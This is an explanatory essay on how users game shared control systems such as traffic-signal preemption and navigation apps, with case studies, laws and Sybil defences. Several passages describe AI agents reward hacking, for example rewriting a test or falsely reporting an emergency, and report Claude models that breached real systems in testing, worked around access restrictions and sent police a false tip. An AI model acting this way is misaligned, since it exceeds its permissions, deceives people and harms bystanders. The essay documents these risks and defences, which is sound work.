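# Agents that reach goals by manipulating shared infrastructure

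## How shared control systems decide whom to serve

A shared control system serves many users and changes what it does in response to their requests or data. Examples include traffic signals, navigation apps, electricity markets, computer job queues and public websites. These systems work well as long as most users tell the truth and ask for no more than they need, but some people have gained private advantages by lying or asking for more. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, have begun to do similar things in experiments and in real use.

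### One request at one intersection

Signal preemption interrupts a traffic signal's normal cycle to give an emergency vehicle a green light. When a fire engine approaches an intersection equipped for preemption, a transmitter on the vehicle sends a request to a roadside receiver, which passes it to the signal controller, the computer that runs the lights. The controller then stops the conflicting traffic and lets the fire engine through, as Khollam (2026) explains in *How Do Emergency Vehicles Get Traffic Lights To Turn Green?*. The idea is decades old, and cities are still adopting it. CBS News' *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders* (2026) describes a new trial with fire and medical vehicles.

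The National Academies' *Preferential Treatment*, a chapter of a US manual on signal timing, divides the process of giving a vehicle priority at traffic lights into five steps. First, the system detects the vehicle upstream of the intersection. The controller then chooses how to change the lights, taking account of any higher-ranking request. Next, it safely ends the conflicting greens. It holds the new green until the vehicle has cleared the intersection or a timer runs out. Finally, the controller recovers, usually by serving the movements that lost their turn before it returns to normal operation.

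Buses usually get something milder. Signal priority might lengthen a green for a late bus, but it keeps the signal's normal cycle and its coordination with the neighbouring signals. Preemption breaks in whatever the signal happens to be doing, and can upset pedestrian crossings and the timing of the whole street. (Official usage is looser. The national manual on traffic control devices from the Federal Highway Administration, or FHWA, defines "priority control" as any means of obtaining or modifying the right of way, which would take in preemption as well.)

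When an emergency vehicle preempts a traffic signal, other drivers usually don't wait long. An FHWA fact sheet on preemption cites a 2003 finding that the average preemption lasted 25 seconds and that side streets usually recovered within one cycle. Getting a coordinated signal back in step with its neighbours can take longer, from one to five cycles according to the National Academies. Emergency crews in a 1970s Denver evaluation saved about 70 seconds on average over six intersections. These numbers are old, and a preemption at a congested junction today could well cause longer delays. But the rough proportions explain why cities accept preemption. It saves the crew about a minute and delays each driver on the side street by a fraction of a minute, which is worthwhile only if there is a real emergency.

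### The parts of a shared control system

The intersection has five parts that recur in every shared control system: users, a channel through which they send requests or data, a decision rule, a limited resource, and people who are disadvantaged by how it is allocated. The decision rule uses the requests or data to allocate the resource, which here is green time. The people disadvantaged by an allocation may or may not be users.

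| System | Users | What they send | Limited resource | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal | Emergency vehicles, buses, other traffic | Requests for a green | Green time | Drivers and pedestrians on the other approaches |
| Navigation app | Drivers | Phone positions, reports of jams | Road space | Drivers and residents on the roads where the traffic ends up |
| Scheme that pays for electricity savings | Power customers | Meter readings | Money for savings | The customers who fund the scheme |
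| Job queue | People or programs with work to run | Job submissions | Computing time | Those whose jobs wait |
| Public website | Visitors | Forms, page requests | Server capacity, staff time | Other visitors and the staff |

Decision rules are often simple. Under the Texas transport department's rules, in TxDOT's *Preemption by Emergency Vehicles*, railroad preemption always overrides an emergency vehicle's request. Signal priority for buses is largely first come, first served, and most controllers have little information about upcoming requests. Vehicle type is at best a rough proxy for need, and order of arrival doesn't measure need at all. A user can therefore get better service, without needing it more, by appearing to belong to a higher-priority class or by submitting a request earlier.

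### Three checks on a request

Before it grants a request, a system can check three things.

Authentication means checking who or what sent a request. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, defines it more narrowly for people with accounts, who show that an account is theirs by proving they control something bound to it, such as a password. Authorisation means checking whether the sender is allowed to make that request. A claim check tests whether what the request says is true, for example that there is an emergency.

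Suppose an ambulance driver on the way to lunch switches on the transmitter that requests green lights. The request passes authentication because it comes from a real ambulance, and it passes authorisation because the city lets ambulances make such requests. Neither check tests whether there is a patient, so strengthening them would not help. A cryptographically signed message, for instance, would only provide stronger evidence that the request came from an ambulance.

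Authorisation is a policy choice about which classes of user get priority, and it can also exclude users who urgently need it. One Virginia city decided to give fire trucks priority at intersections but not ambulances, over the objections of emergency medical officials, as FireRescue1 reported in *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (2026). Under that policy, an ambulance carrying a dying patient gets no more priority than a driver going to lunch.

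Some systems check whether a claim to priority is true, but many of these checks are weak. In 2017 Philadelphia announced police cars that could turn a signal green when their emergency lights were on, according to *Red light, green light* (2017), an Associated Press report. The flashing lights are some evidence of an emergency, but the officer who wants the green light controls them. Evidence from someone else is better. FHWA describes newer, centralised systems linked to dispatch records, which may show the traffic centre that a dispatcher has assigned the vehicle to a high-priority call. FHWA recommends these systems for their cost, reliability and ease of management and does not mention false claims, so the check seems to be a by-product. A particular city with such a system may or may not refuse a green light based on the dispatch record.

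Identifying a device also doesn't identify the person using it. A signal controller can at best identify a transmitter, which anyone in the driver's seat can switch on. Similarly, when an AI agent uses its owner's account on a website, the login identifies the owner even if the agent filled in the form.

### Why a false request pays

An external cost is a loss that someone's decision imposes on other people. The driver going to lunch saves a minute by making other people wait at the red light.

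A system is incentive-compatible if no user can gain by misstating their needs or situation. The signal in the lunch example is not, because a false claim gets the same green light as a true one and has no downside for the driver. Pricing and penalties are ways to change that.

Harm to third parties also helps explain why misuse can go on for a long time. If each false request delays a few dozen strangers by half a minute, none of them has much reason to find out why the light was red, so even a large total delay may draw no complaints.

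### Four routes to misuse

Cases of misuse look very different from one another, so it helps to sort them by how the user gets the advantage.

- **Posing as an entitled user.** The sender has no right to make the request and passes for someone who has, as a Colorado driver did with a transmitter meant for emergency vehicles. Sound authentication would stop this.
- **Sending false data.** The sender may be exactly who it appears to be, but what it reports is untrue: a traffic jam that does not exist, say, or a saving of electricity that the customer has staged. The ambulance driver belongs here. Only a claim check can catch it.
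- **Making permitted requests to excess.** Each request is genuine and allowed, and there are far too many of them. The three checks apply to requests one at a time, so they find nothing wrong. A limit or a price has to do the work.
- **Interfering with other users or with the system itself.** The sender stops competing for a favourable decision and changes who can compete, or how the decision comes out. Shutting down another user's program on a shared server is an example.

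"Spoofing" usually means sending a signal or message that falsely appears to come from an entitled user or to describe a real condition, so the term covers both impersonation and false data. Real cases can also fit both categories. The Colorado driver's transmitter falsely implied an emergency, but impersonation seems the better label because the driver of an ordinary car isn't entitled to send that signal at all. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many users. It may do this to make false data look like the agreement of a crowd, or to get around a limit on how much each user can request.

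Wrongdoing is least clear in cases of excess. A person who resubmits a job every second may have broken no rule, and may reasonably suspect that everyone else is doing the same.

### AI agents and their goals

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an interface to another system. While a chatbot can only answer a question about parking with text, an agent can fill in and submit the permit form on the city's website, which makes it a user of a shared control system like any other. Agents also work with less supervision than chatbots. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence, raises the concern that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

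Developers train and test agents partly by scoring their results, and a score rarely captures everything the developers want. Reward hacking is getting a high score or finishing a task in a way the designers did not intend. For instance, a programming agent told to make a failing test pass might rewrite the test. In a shared control system, reward hacking can affect other people. If an agent's score depends only on how soon its vehicle arrives, it can score as well by falsely reporting an emergency as by finding a faster road.

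A "private goal" is what one user or agent wants from the system, regardless of how that affects others. An AI agent's private goal is usually a task someone gave it, not a secret ambition. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of the instruction "buy me new shoes". The owner has left out the size, budget and deadline, though any reasonable shopper would understand that these matter. An agent might follow the words literally even when that harms things the owner did not mention, which usually include the interests of other people waiting to use the system.

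In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic later concluded that the models had never departed from the exercises they were given. Anthropic was judging its own models, and the exercises called for attacks, so the case is weak evidence about everyday errands. But it suggests that an agent can break into a stranger's computer without pursuing any goal beyond its assigned task.

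### Three sources of trouble

The four routes describe how misuse happens. When AI agents are involved, it can also start in different ways: an owner may order it, an agent may find it unprompted, or many agents' ordinary requests may add up to harm. This division loosely parallels the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as Australia's Department of Industry describes them in *International AI safety report 2026*. The report's categories are much wider, however, and its systemic risks include effects on the labour market.

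In the familiar case, an agent's owner orders the misuse. For example, someone who wants less traffic on their street can tell an agent to file false reports of a blockage. The agent makes this quicker and easier, and perhaps lets one person do what used to take a dozen neighbours, but the owner chose to deceive and is responsible for it.

In other cases, nobody asks for the misuse. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on real websites. The company considers the impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one incident, a model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

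When a false report arrives from a valid account, the operator of the system often cannot tell whether the owner ordered it or the agent sent it unprompted. Even the owner's instructions may not settle the question. "Get me there as fast as you can" does not order a false report, but an owner who repeats the instruction after seeing the agent send one has come fairly close to ordering another.

Many agents acting at once can cause harm through requests that would each be harmless alone, even if no agent lies or follows a bad instruction. People can do this too, as in a holiday traffic jam, but their habits differ, which spreads out their requests. Copies of one AI model differ much less. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. If agents this similar all want a parking permit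 or a slot on a server, many may ask for it in the same way at the same time.

Traffic engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. Some bus operators at first used full signal preemption, the same treatment fire engines get. The buses' requests were legitimate, but they came all day, and the National Academies record that operators largely gave up the practice because it disrupted signal timing so often. Signal priority, a milder treatment, was developed to give buses some help without that disruption.

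## Drivers who used emergency transmitters to get green lights

For about thirty years, traffic signals in many American cities would turn green for anyone with the right transmitter. This mattered little while fire and police departments were almost the only buyers. In 2003 cheaper transmitters came on the market, and some ordinary drivers bought them. State legislatures and then Congress made using them a crime.

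### Why the signals couldn't tell who was asking

The idea of changing traffic lights to let fire engines through is nearly as old as the traffic light. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Preemption for Emergency Vehicles* (2006), a study of systems in three places, quotes engineering guidance from 1929 that recommends a way to interrupt coordinated signals for "runs of fire apparatus". Some early systems turned lights green in a preset sequence from a fire station towards the emergency. Emitters for vehicles and detectors for signals became available in the late 1960s, which let a crew trigger each light as it approached.

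Cities wanted signal preemption so that emergency vehicles could travel faster and more safely. In Fairfax County, Virginia, crews saved 30 to 45 seconds at each busy intersection along one highway. In Plano, Texas, emergency-vehicle crashes at intersections fell from an average of 2.3 a year to fewer than one every five years. The Federal Highway Administration published the study to help other places adopt the technology, so these are probably favourable examples, but a large fall in crashes is a strong reason to have it.

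Engineers time the signals along a street so that a group of cars released by one signal meets a green at the next, and preemption interrupts this timing. After preemption ends, the controller runs longer or shorter cycles than usual until it matches the timing plan again, according to *Methodology to Assess Traffic Signal Transition Strategies Employed to Exit Preemption Control* (Virginia Tech, 2007). Until then, drivers along the street stop more often, according to *Minimizing Signal Transition Impact at Intersections*.

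The receivers in early vehicle-based systems changed the traffic signal when they detected a particular kind of flashing light, and they had no way to authenticate the sender. The price and the manufacturer's choice of customers limited who could get a transmitter. Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2004) records that 3M, which developed the technology, sold it exclusively to police and fire departments, at prices from about $1,400 before installation. This arrangement was reasonable as long as nobody else made a transmitter.

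By 2003 the main manufacturers also sold encrypted systems that could lock out unauthorised devices. But these cost roughly $2,500 more per unit, according to Associated Press' *Traffic-Signal Change Devices a Concern* (2003), and many cities had bought their receivers before encryption was available.

### Cheap transmitters go on sale

In January 2003 a Minnesota company called FAC of America began selling a transmitter for about $300, less than half the previous price. The company's president said he wanted to help public safety departments with tight budgets and turned down requests from private individuals. But in early 2004 Hefley, a reporter for the *Everett Herald* in Washington state, found a website that advertised the devices to private investigators, doctors and expecting couples as available to anyone. A man listed as a dealer on another site had become registered by applying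 online.

On a Monday in early November 2003, the Associated Press found some of the cheap transmitters for sale on eBay. By Wednesday afternoon eBay said it had barred them and suspended at least one user for selling one, though its spokeswoman would not say when the ban began. The ban doesn't seem to have worked very well. Carter (2004), in *Editor's Column January 2004*, a column for emergency responders, quotes a colleague who wrote that the devices were "routinely appearing" in internet auctions, often with a disclaimer that only authorised users could buy them.

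Many signals were exposed to unauthorised transmitters. A 2002 federal survey had counted about 26,500 intersections with preemption in the 78 largest metropolitan areas. Nobody knew how many of them could reject such a transmitter, but a Minnesota state engineer told the Associated Press that only a handful of the 640 signals he oversaw had the part that allowed encryption.

Michigan was one of the first states to act. Interfering with a traffic signal was already illegal there, but only as a civil infraction, like many traffic violations. The Michigan Legislature's *Traffic Light Changers* (2003), an analysis of two Senate bills, gives supporters' reasons for criminal penalties. Impatient drivers could cause crashes at the intersections where they used the devices and, because lights are often synchronised, "chaos for blocks" around. Communities with older receivers would have to pay to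 upgrade them or switch them off, and newer technology could defeat even the upgraded ones. Supporters therefore wanted criminal penalties in place before a dangerous situation arose.

That last reason was a forecast. According to the analysis, there were no data on how many people the new offences would apply to. The law took effect in June 2004.

### Two years of green lights in Longmont

In the best-documented case, police in Longmont, Colorado, cited a man on March 29, 2006, for using a strobe-like device to change traffic signals. He had bought it on eBay for $100 and used it to shorten his commute. He told the local newspaper that he had owned it for two years and that it had "paid for itself", according to Associated Press' *No Green Light for Driver with Traffic Signal Gadget* (2006). The police report quotes him as saying he was always running late. If he remembered the two years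 correctly, he bought the device around spring 2004, some months after eBay said it had banned such devices.

The signal system did not identify the driver, but city traffic engineers noticed repeated disruptions at certain intersections and then saw that a white Ford pickup was passing whenever they happened. He commuted by the same route every day, which eventually made the pattern noticeable, although identifying him still took about two years.

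Police confiscated the device and gave him a $50 ticket for suspicion of interfering with a traffic signal. Engadget's *Opticon-toting driver gets $50 fine for changing traffic light* (2006) treated the episode lightly. A traffic engineer said Longmont would update its system that year to block unauthorised signals. He estimated the cost at about $75,000, according to *signal changer*, a forum post that reproduces local press coverage. A forum post is a weak source for a number, but the order of magnitude is plausible given what encrypted equipment cost. It would be unfair to attribute the whole cost to him, because the city already had good reason to replace receivers that accepted a stranger's transmitter.

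San Luis Obispo, California, had the same problem and had not found the culprit when New Times, a local newspaper, wrote about it. Tim Bochum, deputy director of the city's public works department, was looking into reports of misuse when he watched a signal "go into preemption with no emergency vehicles in the area". Several cars were driving through at the time, and he could not tell which driver had made the false request.

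The city disabled the receiver at that intersection, and Caltrans, the state transport department, disabled others along a stretch of Highway 1. This stopped the misuse at those signals, but ambulances and fire engines also lost preemption there until the city could reprogram its receivers or find a grant for new ones. The people most harmed by a few drivers' impatience may have been those waiting for an ambulance.

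Officials in Carlsbad, also in California, had more success with newer equipment. *Preempting the preempters*, a post on the emergency-services blog STATter911 that quotes two local television stations, describes a system that linked all 55 signals on the town's main corridors and raised an alert when one behaved oddly. The system detected a false request from a van, and within minutes a motorcycle officer caught the driver, who faced a fine starting at $2,000.

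Hobbyists have since shown that a general-purpose gadget can imitate the emergency transmitters. Schneier (2023) noted this in *A Device to Turn Traffic Lights Green* and warned that imitating them is very illegal.

### What a false green costs

In a hypothetical example, a driver uses a transmitter at one intersection and saves 30 seconds, while twenty drivers on the cross street lose 25 seconds each.

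20 × 25 seconds = 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes

The cross-street drivers together lose almost 17 times what the driver with the transmitter gains.

The 25 seconds is the average length of a preemption in the FHWA fact sheet, and individual delays would vary. A driver who arrives just before the preemption ends loses less time, and one who misses a whole green because of it could lose much more.

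This calculation overstates the harm in one respect, because it leaves out the other drivers on the cheat's street, who also get the extra green time. If ten other cars are travelling alongside the driver and each also saves 30 seconds, the eleven cars gain 330 seconds in total, and the net loss from the change of lights falls to 170 seconds.

The signal may then need several cycles to get back in step with its neighbours, and the delay this causes benefits nobody. Suppose it takes three cycles, and in each of them 40 drivers lose five seconds at a red light they would otherwise have missed. That adds 600 seconds of delay, more than the original wait on the cross street. On these assumptions the net loss is 770 seconds, and most of it falls on people who were nowhere near the intersection when the driver pressed the button and have no way of knowing that he caused their red light.

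The recovery figure could easily be too high. Nelson and Bullock (2000), in *Impact of Emergency Vehicle Preemption on Signalized Corridor Operation*, found that a single preemption had a minimal effect on overall travel time and delay through a network of signals. When several emergency vehicles preempted signals at short intervals, the average journey along the main road took 20 to 30 seconds longer in the worst case. This suggests that one cheat on a quiet day does very little damage and that the damage grows faster than the number of cheats, because each new request may arrive before the signals have recovered from the last one.

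Even one cheat's small delays add up, though. If the driver does this at three intersections on the way to work and again on the way home, 230 days a year for two years, he makes 2,760 false requests and saves 23 hours. People on the cross streets lose about 383 hours in total, though none of them loses more than half a minute at a time. This estimate leaves out both the recovery and the time saved by drivers who benefit alongside him.

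Officials worried about safety as well as delay, which is the milder harm. A Caltrans spokesman asked readers of New Times to imagine an ambulance approaching an intersection while a driver on another street turns the ambulance's green light red. Firefighters in Washington state pointed out that commuters, unlike fire crews, have no lights and sirens to warn people they are coming. These dangers are real, but none of the reports from Longmont, San Luis Obispo or Carlsbad mentions a crash. A preempted signal also still ends the other greens in the normal safe way, so cross traffic gets a warning.

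### How rare was it?

Concern about the devices may have been exaggerated. The Associated Press reported in November 2003 that law enforcement agencies had seen no problems from them. A writer for *Car and Driver* bought one, tested it on the road with inconclusive results and decided, according to Carter, that the devices were a non-issue and that legislators had better things to do.

Maryland's record looks the most impressive. About 1,000 state-maintained signals had infrared control, and only about 100 of those had secure sensors. Yet the state's director of traffic and safety said there was no evidence that any outsider had illegally changed a light in nearly 15 years, according to Automotive Fleet's *Traffic Light Switcher Makes Critics See Red* (2003), which drew on a *Washington Post* article. A few months later, the state highway agency again reported no incidents, but it was planning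 to spend about $2 million to secure its remaining signals.

There are two problems with relying on this record. For almost all of those 15 years, transmitters were expensive and manufacturers sold them to emergency services, so a clean history is little evidence of what would happen once anyone could buy one for $300. It also isn't clear what evidence of misuse the state would have had. If a receiver cannot distinguish between transmitters, any log based on it would not show which requests were false. To find a false request, someone would have to compare the preemptions with the movements of real emergency vehicles or see it happen at the intersection.

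The known cases came to light largely by chance. In Mountlake Terrace, Washington, in January 2004, one incident was reported only because a maintenance crew happened to be working on a signal when it changed unexpectedly and a red sports car went through. Police and lawmakers in the state told Hefley they did not know how often people were using the devices.

Drivers who misuse transmitters are harder to find at signals with frequent preemptions. The article *Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption* cites a 2005 report that some traffic signals in the Las Vegas area had as many as 400 emergency preemptions in a week. A commuter who triggered one of those signals twice a day, five days a week, would add 10 requests to the 400, an increase of 2.5 per cent. Newer controllers record events in much finer detail, and *Enhancing Traffic Control Systems to Reduce Emissions and Fuel Consumption* proposes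 using such data to measure how long each preemption lasts and how long the signal takes to recover. These measurements would help an agency see how much preemption disrupts traffic, but they wouldn't be enough on their own to show whether there was an emergency.

Still, the sceptics were probably closer to the truth than the legislators who warned of havoc. Longmont's traffic engineers eventually noticed a single driver using one of these devices, so a city's engineers would surely have noticed thousands of drivers using them every day. Misuse was probably uncommon everywhere, and the known cases are probably only a part of it, though nobody knows how large a part. Court cases do not help much with the estimate. No prosecution since 2015 seems to have made the news, although federal court records may hold some that the press missed.

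### What the law forbids

The driver whom police stopped in Longmont got a city ticket, although using an emergency transmitter to get green lights appears to have been a federal crime for more than seven months by then. Congress had added section 39 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the main body of federal criminal law, in August 2005.

The section creates two offences. Anyone who knowingly sells a "traffic signal preemption transmitter" to a "nonqualifying user" faces up to a year in prison, a fine or both. A nonqualifying user who uses one without authorisation faces up to six months, a fine or both. Each offence must be in or affect interstate or foreign commerce, the usual basis for federal power over such conduct. The heavier penalty for sellers makes sense, since one dealer can supply many drivers.

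Under the federal definition, a nonqualifying user is a person who uses a transmitter and is not acting on behalf of a public agency, or of a private corporation authorised by law to provide services such as fire protection, policing, emergency medicine, transit or maintenance for a government body. People who use a transmitter for teaching are exempt. The list of services extends beyond ambulances and fire engines, perhaps because other groups were already using preemption equipment. FAC of America had told Maryland's analysts that its users included mass transit, private detectives, funeral processions and street maintenance crews. Buses and road crews can qualify under the federal definition, but private detectives and funeral processions generally cannot.

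State laws differ a good deal in which acts they punish and how severely. The maximum penalties below come from the Michigan Vehicle Code's *Portable signal preemptive device; prohibitions; penalties; exceptions; definitions*, the federal section, and the Ohio Revised Code's *Portable signal preemption devices prohibited*. A Michigan court can impose both the fine and imprisonment.

| Law | Possession | Use | Sale to someone not entitled |
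|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2004 | 90 days or $5,000 | 2 years or $10,000, rising to 15 years or $25,000 if someone dies | 2 years or $10,000 |
| Federal, 2005 | No offence | 6 months or a fine | 1 year or a fine |
| Ohio, 2025 version | Fourth-degree misdemeanour | First-degree misdemeanour | Not in this section |

These statutes also differ on an ambulance driver who uses a transmitter to get a green light on the way to lunch. The federal offence depends on whom the driver is acting for. A prosecutor would have to argue that someone on shift in a city ambulance was not acting on the city's behalf, and might well lose. Ohio allows police officers and the crews of public safety vehicles to possess a transmitter, but they may use it only when responding to an emergency call. The 2025 version adds snow-plough drivers, who may use theirs only in a serious weather emergency. Ohio's rule therefore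 covers authorised users who falsely claim to need a green light, although someone still has to find out that there was no call.

### Would it cover software?

Congress wrote section 39 with dashboard transmitters in mind, but many requests for green lights no longer come from them. In the centralised systems that FHWA recommends, software sends the request to the signal over a network. It is unclear whether section 39 would apply to someone who sent a false request that way, and the courts do not seem to have settled the question.

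The statute defines a transmitter as "any mechanism that can change or alter a traffic signal's phase time or sequence". Taken literally, that includes a computer program. The legislative history supports this reading. An earlier bill, summarised in ProPublica's *Safe Intersections Act of 2003*, covered only devices or mechanisms that emit infrared signals, but the version Congress passed two years later has no such limit.

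But read literally, the section would also cover pedestrians who press the button to cross the road, because the button can change a signal's phase time. At many intersections, so can a car that stops over a sensor in the road. Congress presumably did not mean to criminalize pedestrians, so a court would look for a narrower meaning, most obviously in the words "signal preemption transmitter." A program that sends a preemption request over a network fits those words comfortably, so the section probably covers it.

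Some state laws are a worse fit. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Traffic control signal preemption devices* defines the device as one that changes a traffic light by sending a pulse of light or other signal to a detector attached to it. A request sent through a city's central computer doesn't need that detector. Michigan and Ohio both define a device by what it can do "if activated by a person". That wording probably still covers a program activated by an AI agent, since it describes what the device is capable of, and a person could activate the same program.

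With an AI agent, the harder problem is deciding whom to charge. An owner who tells an agent to get green lights by posing as an ambulance has plainly used the program to do it. If the agent comes up with the idea itself, it is much less clear that the owner "makes unauthorized use" of anything. The federal use offence, unlike the sale offence, does not include the word "knowingly", but a court might still be reluctant to convict an owner who did not know what the software was doing.

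Prosecutors may have easier options when someone interferes with signals through a computer network. Halbur (2008) reports in *Traffic Hackers* that two Los Angeles traffic engineers each pleaded guilty to a felony count of illegally accessing a city computer after breaking into the city's signal control system in 2006, hours before a labour protest. The city needed four days to get the system fully working again.

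Both kinds of law become awkward to apply when nobody breaks in or asks for a green light. For example, a person can change how traffic moves by sending false car locations to an app that is open to contributions from everyone, which would be hard to classify as using a preemption transmitter.

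## False traffic reports sent to navigation apps

Navigation apps take traffic data from anyone with a phone, without requiring proof that they are entitled to send it. At least two people have publicly admitted to misleading an app: a Maryland resident who wanted commuters off his street, and a Berlin artist with a cart full of phones. Neither succeeded for long. The resident's case is harder to judge because an app had helped send the traffic to his street.

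### How phones become a traffic map

*Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explains that Google Maps combines several kinds of data. Phones running the app send their positions, which show how fast cars are moving on each road. Past records show the normal speed there at that hour. Local governments supply speed limits and restrictions, and drivers report crashes, closures and objects on the road. Software then predicts how long each route will take and steers drivers away from roads where it predicts heavy traffic. According to Google's documentation, the predictions rely more on past records on roads with few phones.

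Suppose the main road across a town takes 12 minutes and a residential street takes 15, so the app sends everyone along the main road. If false reports of a traffic jam add five minutes to the estimate for the main road, the residential street now looks two minutes faster, and real cars start to use it.

Navigation apps rely mainly on other drivers to check a driver's report. When someone reports a hazard, Google Maps asks other users to confirm it, and the report normally expires if nobody does, according to McNeal's *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (2026).

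### A resident against Waze

Timothy Connor, a water engineer, lived on a quiet street in Takoma Park, Maryland. Hendrix (2016) reported in *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze at war*, an article for *The Washington Post*, that traffic past his house rose by several hundred cars an hour during a long road repair several blocks away. The repair had a marked detour, but Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, and its competitors were showing drivers a shortcut down his street.

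Connor first tried honest methods, but none of them stopped the traffic. According to the full story, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*, he complained to the town's public works and police departments, and he and his neighbours put up "No Through Traffic" signs. He set out two plastic figures to warn drivers about children, but a car hit one and somebody stole the other. His city councilman called Google and used the apps' feedback feature to point out the official detour.

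Every rush hour, Connor reported a crash, a speed trap or some other blockage that did not exist. He had read about people doing this in Southern California, where neighbours sometimes filed the same false report together to make it more credible. "It didn't do much," he told the *Post*, and within two weeks his reports had stopped appearing on the map because he had been banned from the app.

Waze's officials said that the system can detect whether a user is moving and constantly corrects itself with data from other drivers. Julie Mossler, the company's head of communications, said that the next ten people to pass a fake accident would report that it wasn't there. The story does not specify which of these checks caught Connor. If he filed his reports from home, the first check would have shown that he wasn't moving, and the many commuters on his street could have contradicted his reports.

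Waze said it suspended users it suspected of tampering with the map. In its current rules for Google Maps, Google similarly treats fraudulent or malicious data as spam and says it will ban users involved in it.

### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a small red cart through nearly empty streets in Berlin. The cart held 99 phones, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam wherever he went, including outside Google's offices. CNN reported that he had borrowed some of the phones from friends and rented the others. The Next Web reported that the performance had taken place the previous summer.

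Weckert said in The Irish Times' *Berlin artist ‘hacks’ Google Maps to cause fake traffic alert* that he wanted to show how maps based on live data can change people's behaviour even when the data are flawed. He wasn't trying to get anywhere faster. He got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge jam although there was hardly a car nearby. The demonstrators had unintentionally caused the false report by walking slowly with phones in their pockets, which looked like slow traffic.

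Most of the evidence that the stunt worked comes from Weckert himself. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* at first warned that he might have faked it, and Google declined to tell The Irish Times whether it had happened. But the company told 9to5Google that it hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon", which comes close to admitting that it had. In Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert insisted it was real and said he kept the date secret to protect the accounts on the phones. It probably happened much as he described, though there is no evidence that any driver changed route because of it.

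There is also no sign that Google noticed the cart before the video came out. But the false jam disappeared when another vehicle using Google Maps drove past, according to Weckert's account in 9to5Google.

Weckert's trick was close to a Sybil attack, since one man with a cart looked like 99 drivers. But each phone was real and was moving slowly down the street. The error was inferring a line of slow cars from 99 slow phones, so stronger authentication of the phones would not have helped.

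### How long a false report lasts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, measured how long false accidents and traffic jams stayed on Waze. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested Waze on empty roads in the early hours and stopped if a real user came near. A false accident stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row reported that it was not there. A false jam lasted up to 30 minutes on an empty road, but disappeared within two to five minutes once the measured speed returned to normal.

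These numbers help explain why Connor's reports had so little effect. One afternoon he counted a car every two seconds. If one driver in fifty used Waze and responded to the report, it would take about 100 cars, or a little over three minutes, to get the two responses that removed it, and heavier traffic would shorten that time.

Passing drivers are a much weaker check on a false closure, since people who believe a road is closed tend not to drive on it. For more than half a day in March 2026, Google Maps showed part of the A3, a major German motorway, as closed when it was open. Many drivers left the motorway and ended up in Wiesbaden's rush-hour traffic, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*. Some drivers presumably ignored the app and stayed on the A3 at normal speed, but this did not remove the false closure from the map.

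Something similar happened in Scotland that September. Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 as closed and sent drivers down a single-lane road, where some had to reverse to get out (deCourville, 2026, *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*). People in three villages could not leave their homes, according to *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026). Google said it had fixed the problem, but users reported trouble for days afterwards.

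Automatic expiry can fail too. In October 2026 an apparent bug left incident reports on Google Maps for hours or days, according to McNeal. None of these errors is known to have been deliberate, but they suggest that if someone got a false closure past Google's checks, it could do far more damage than Connor's reports did.

### Trust earned by meeting other phones

Many fake users are more dangerous than one, because they can outvote the real drivers who would otherwise correct the map. Wang and colleagues showed that software could pose as large numbers of phones on Waze. Their proposed defence relies on physical proximity to other people's phones, which software cannot easily fake.

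When two phones running the app come within about 80 metres of each other, the server can instruct one to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other to send back the code it receives. The signal has a short range, so a correct reply shows that the phones were close together. In tests between cars on a highway, this worked 98 per cent of the time at distances under 80 metres. The server records a link between the two phones and strengthens it each time they meet.

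A few public Wi-Fi networks at known locations, such as hotels, serve as trusted starting points. The server then calculates how much trust reaches each phone. Imagine a walk that starts at a trusted point and moves at random from one linked phone to another, following strong links more often. After a small number of steps:

trust score = chance that the walk is at this phone ÷ number of links the phone has

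The division corrects for the fact that a walk lands more often on a phone with many links, whoever owns it. The owner of fake phones can create any number of links among them, but can link them to everyone else only through real phones that the owner has carried past other drivers. Few walks cross those links, so the fake phones get low scores.

The researchers tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 fake ones. When all the fakes were connected through a single real phone, a randomly chosen fake ranked below a randomly chosen real user more than 98 per cent of the time. Small groups were a little harder to detect, and for a group of 20 the figure was 90 per cent. To make the ranking no better than chance, the attacker needed at least 500 real phones, far more than most people annoyed about traffic would bother to obtain.

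The operator must still choose a cutoff in the ranking. To estimate error rates, the researchers treated the bottom 10 per cent of users, or 1,100 out of 11,000, as fake. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have wrongly flagged 100 of the 10,000 real drivers. Waze could flag fewer users, but it would then miss more fakes. The mistakes would probably fall most often on new users and people who drive on quiet roads, since they have encountered the fewest other phones.

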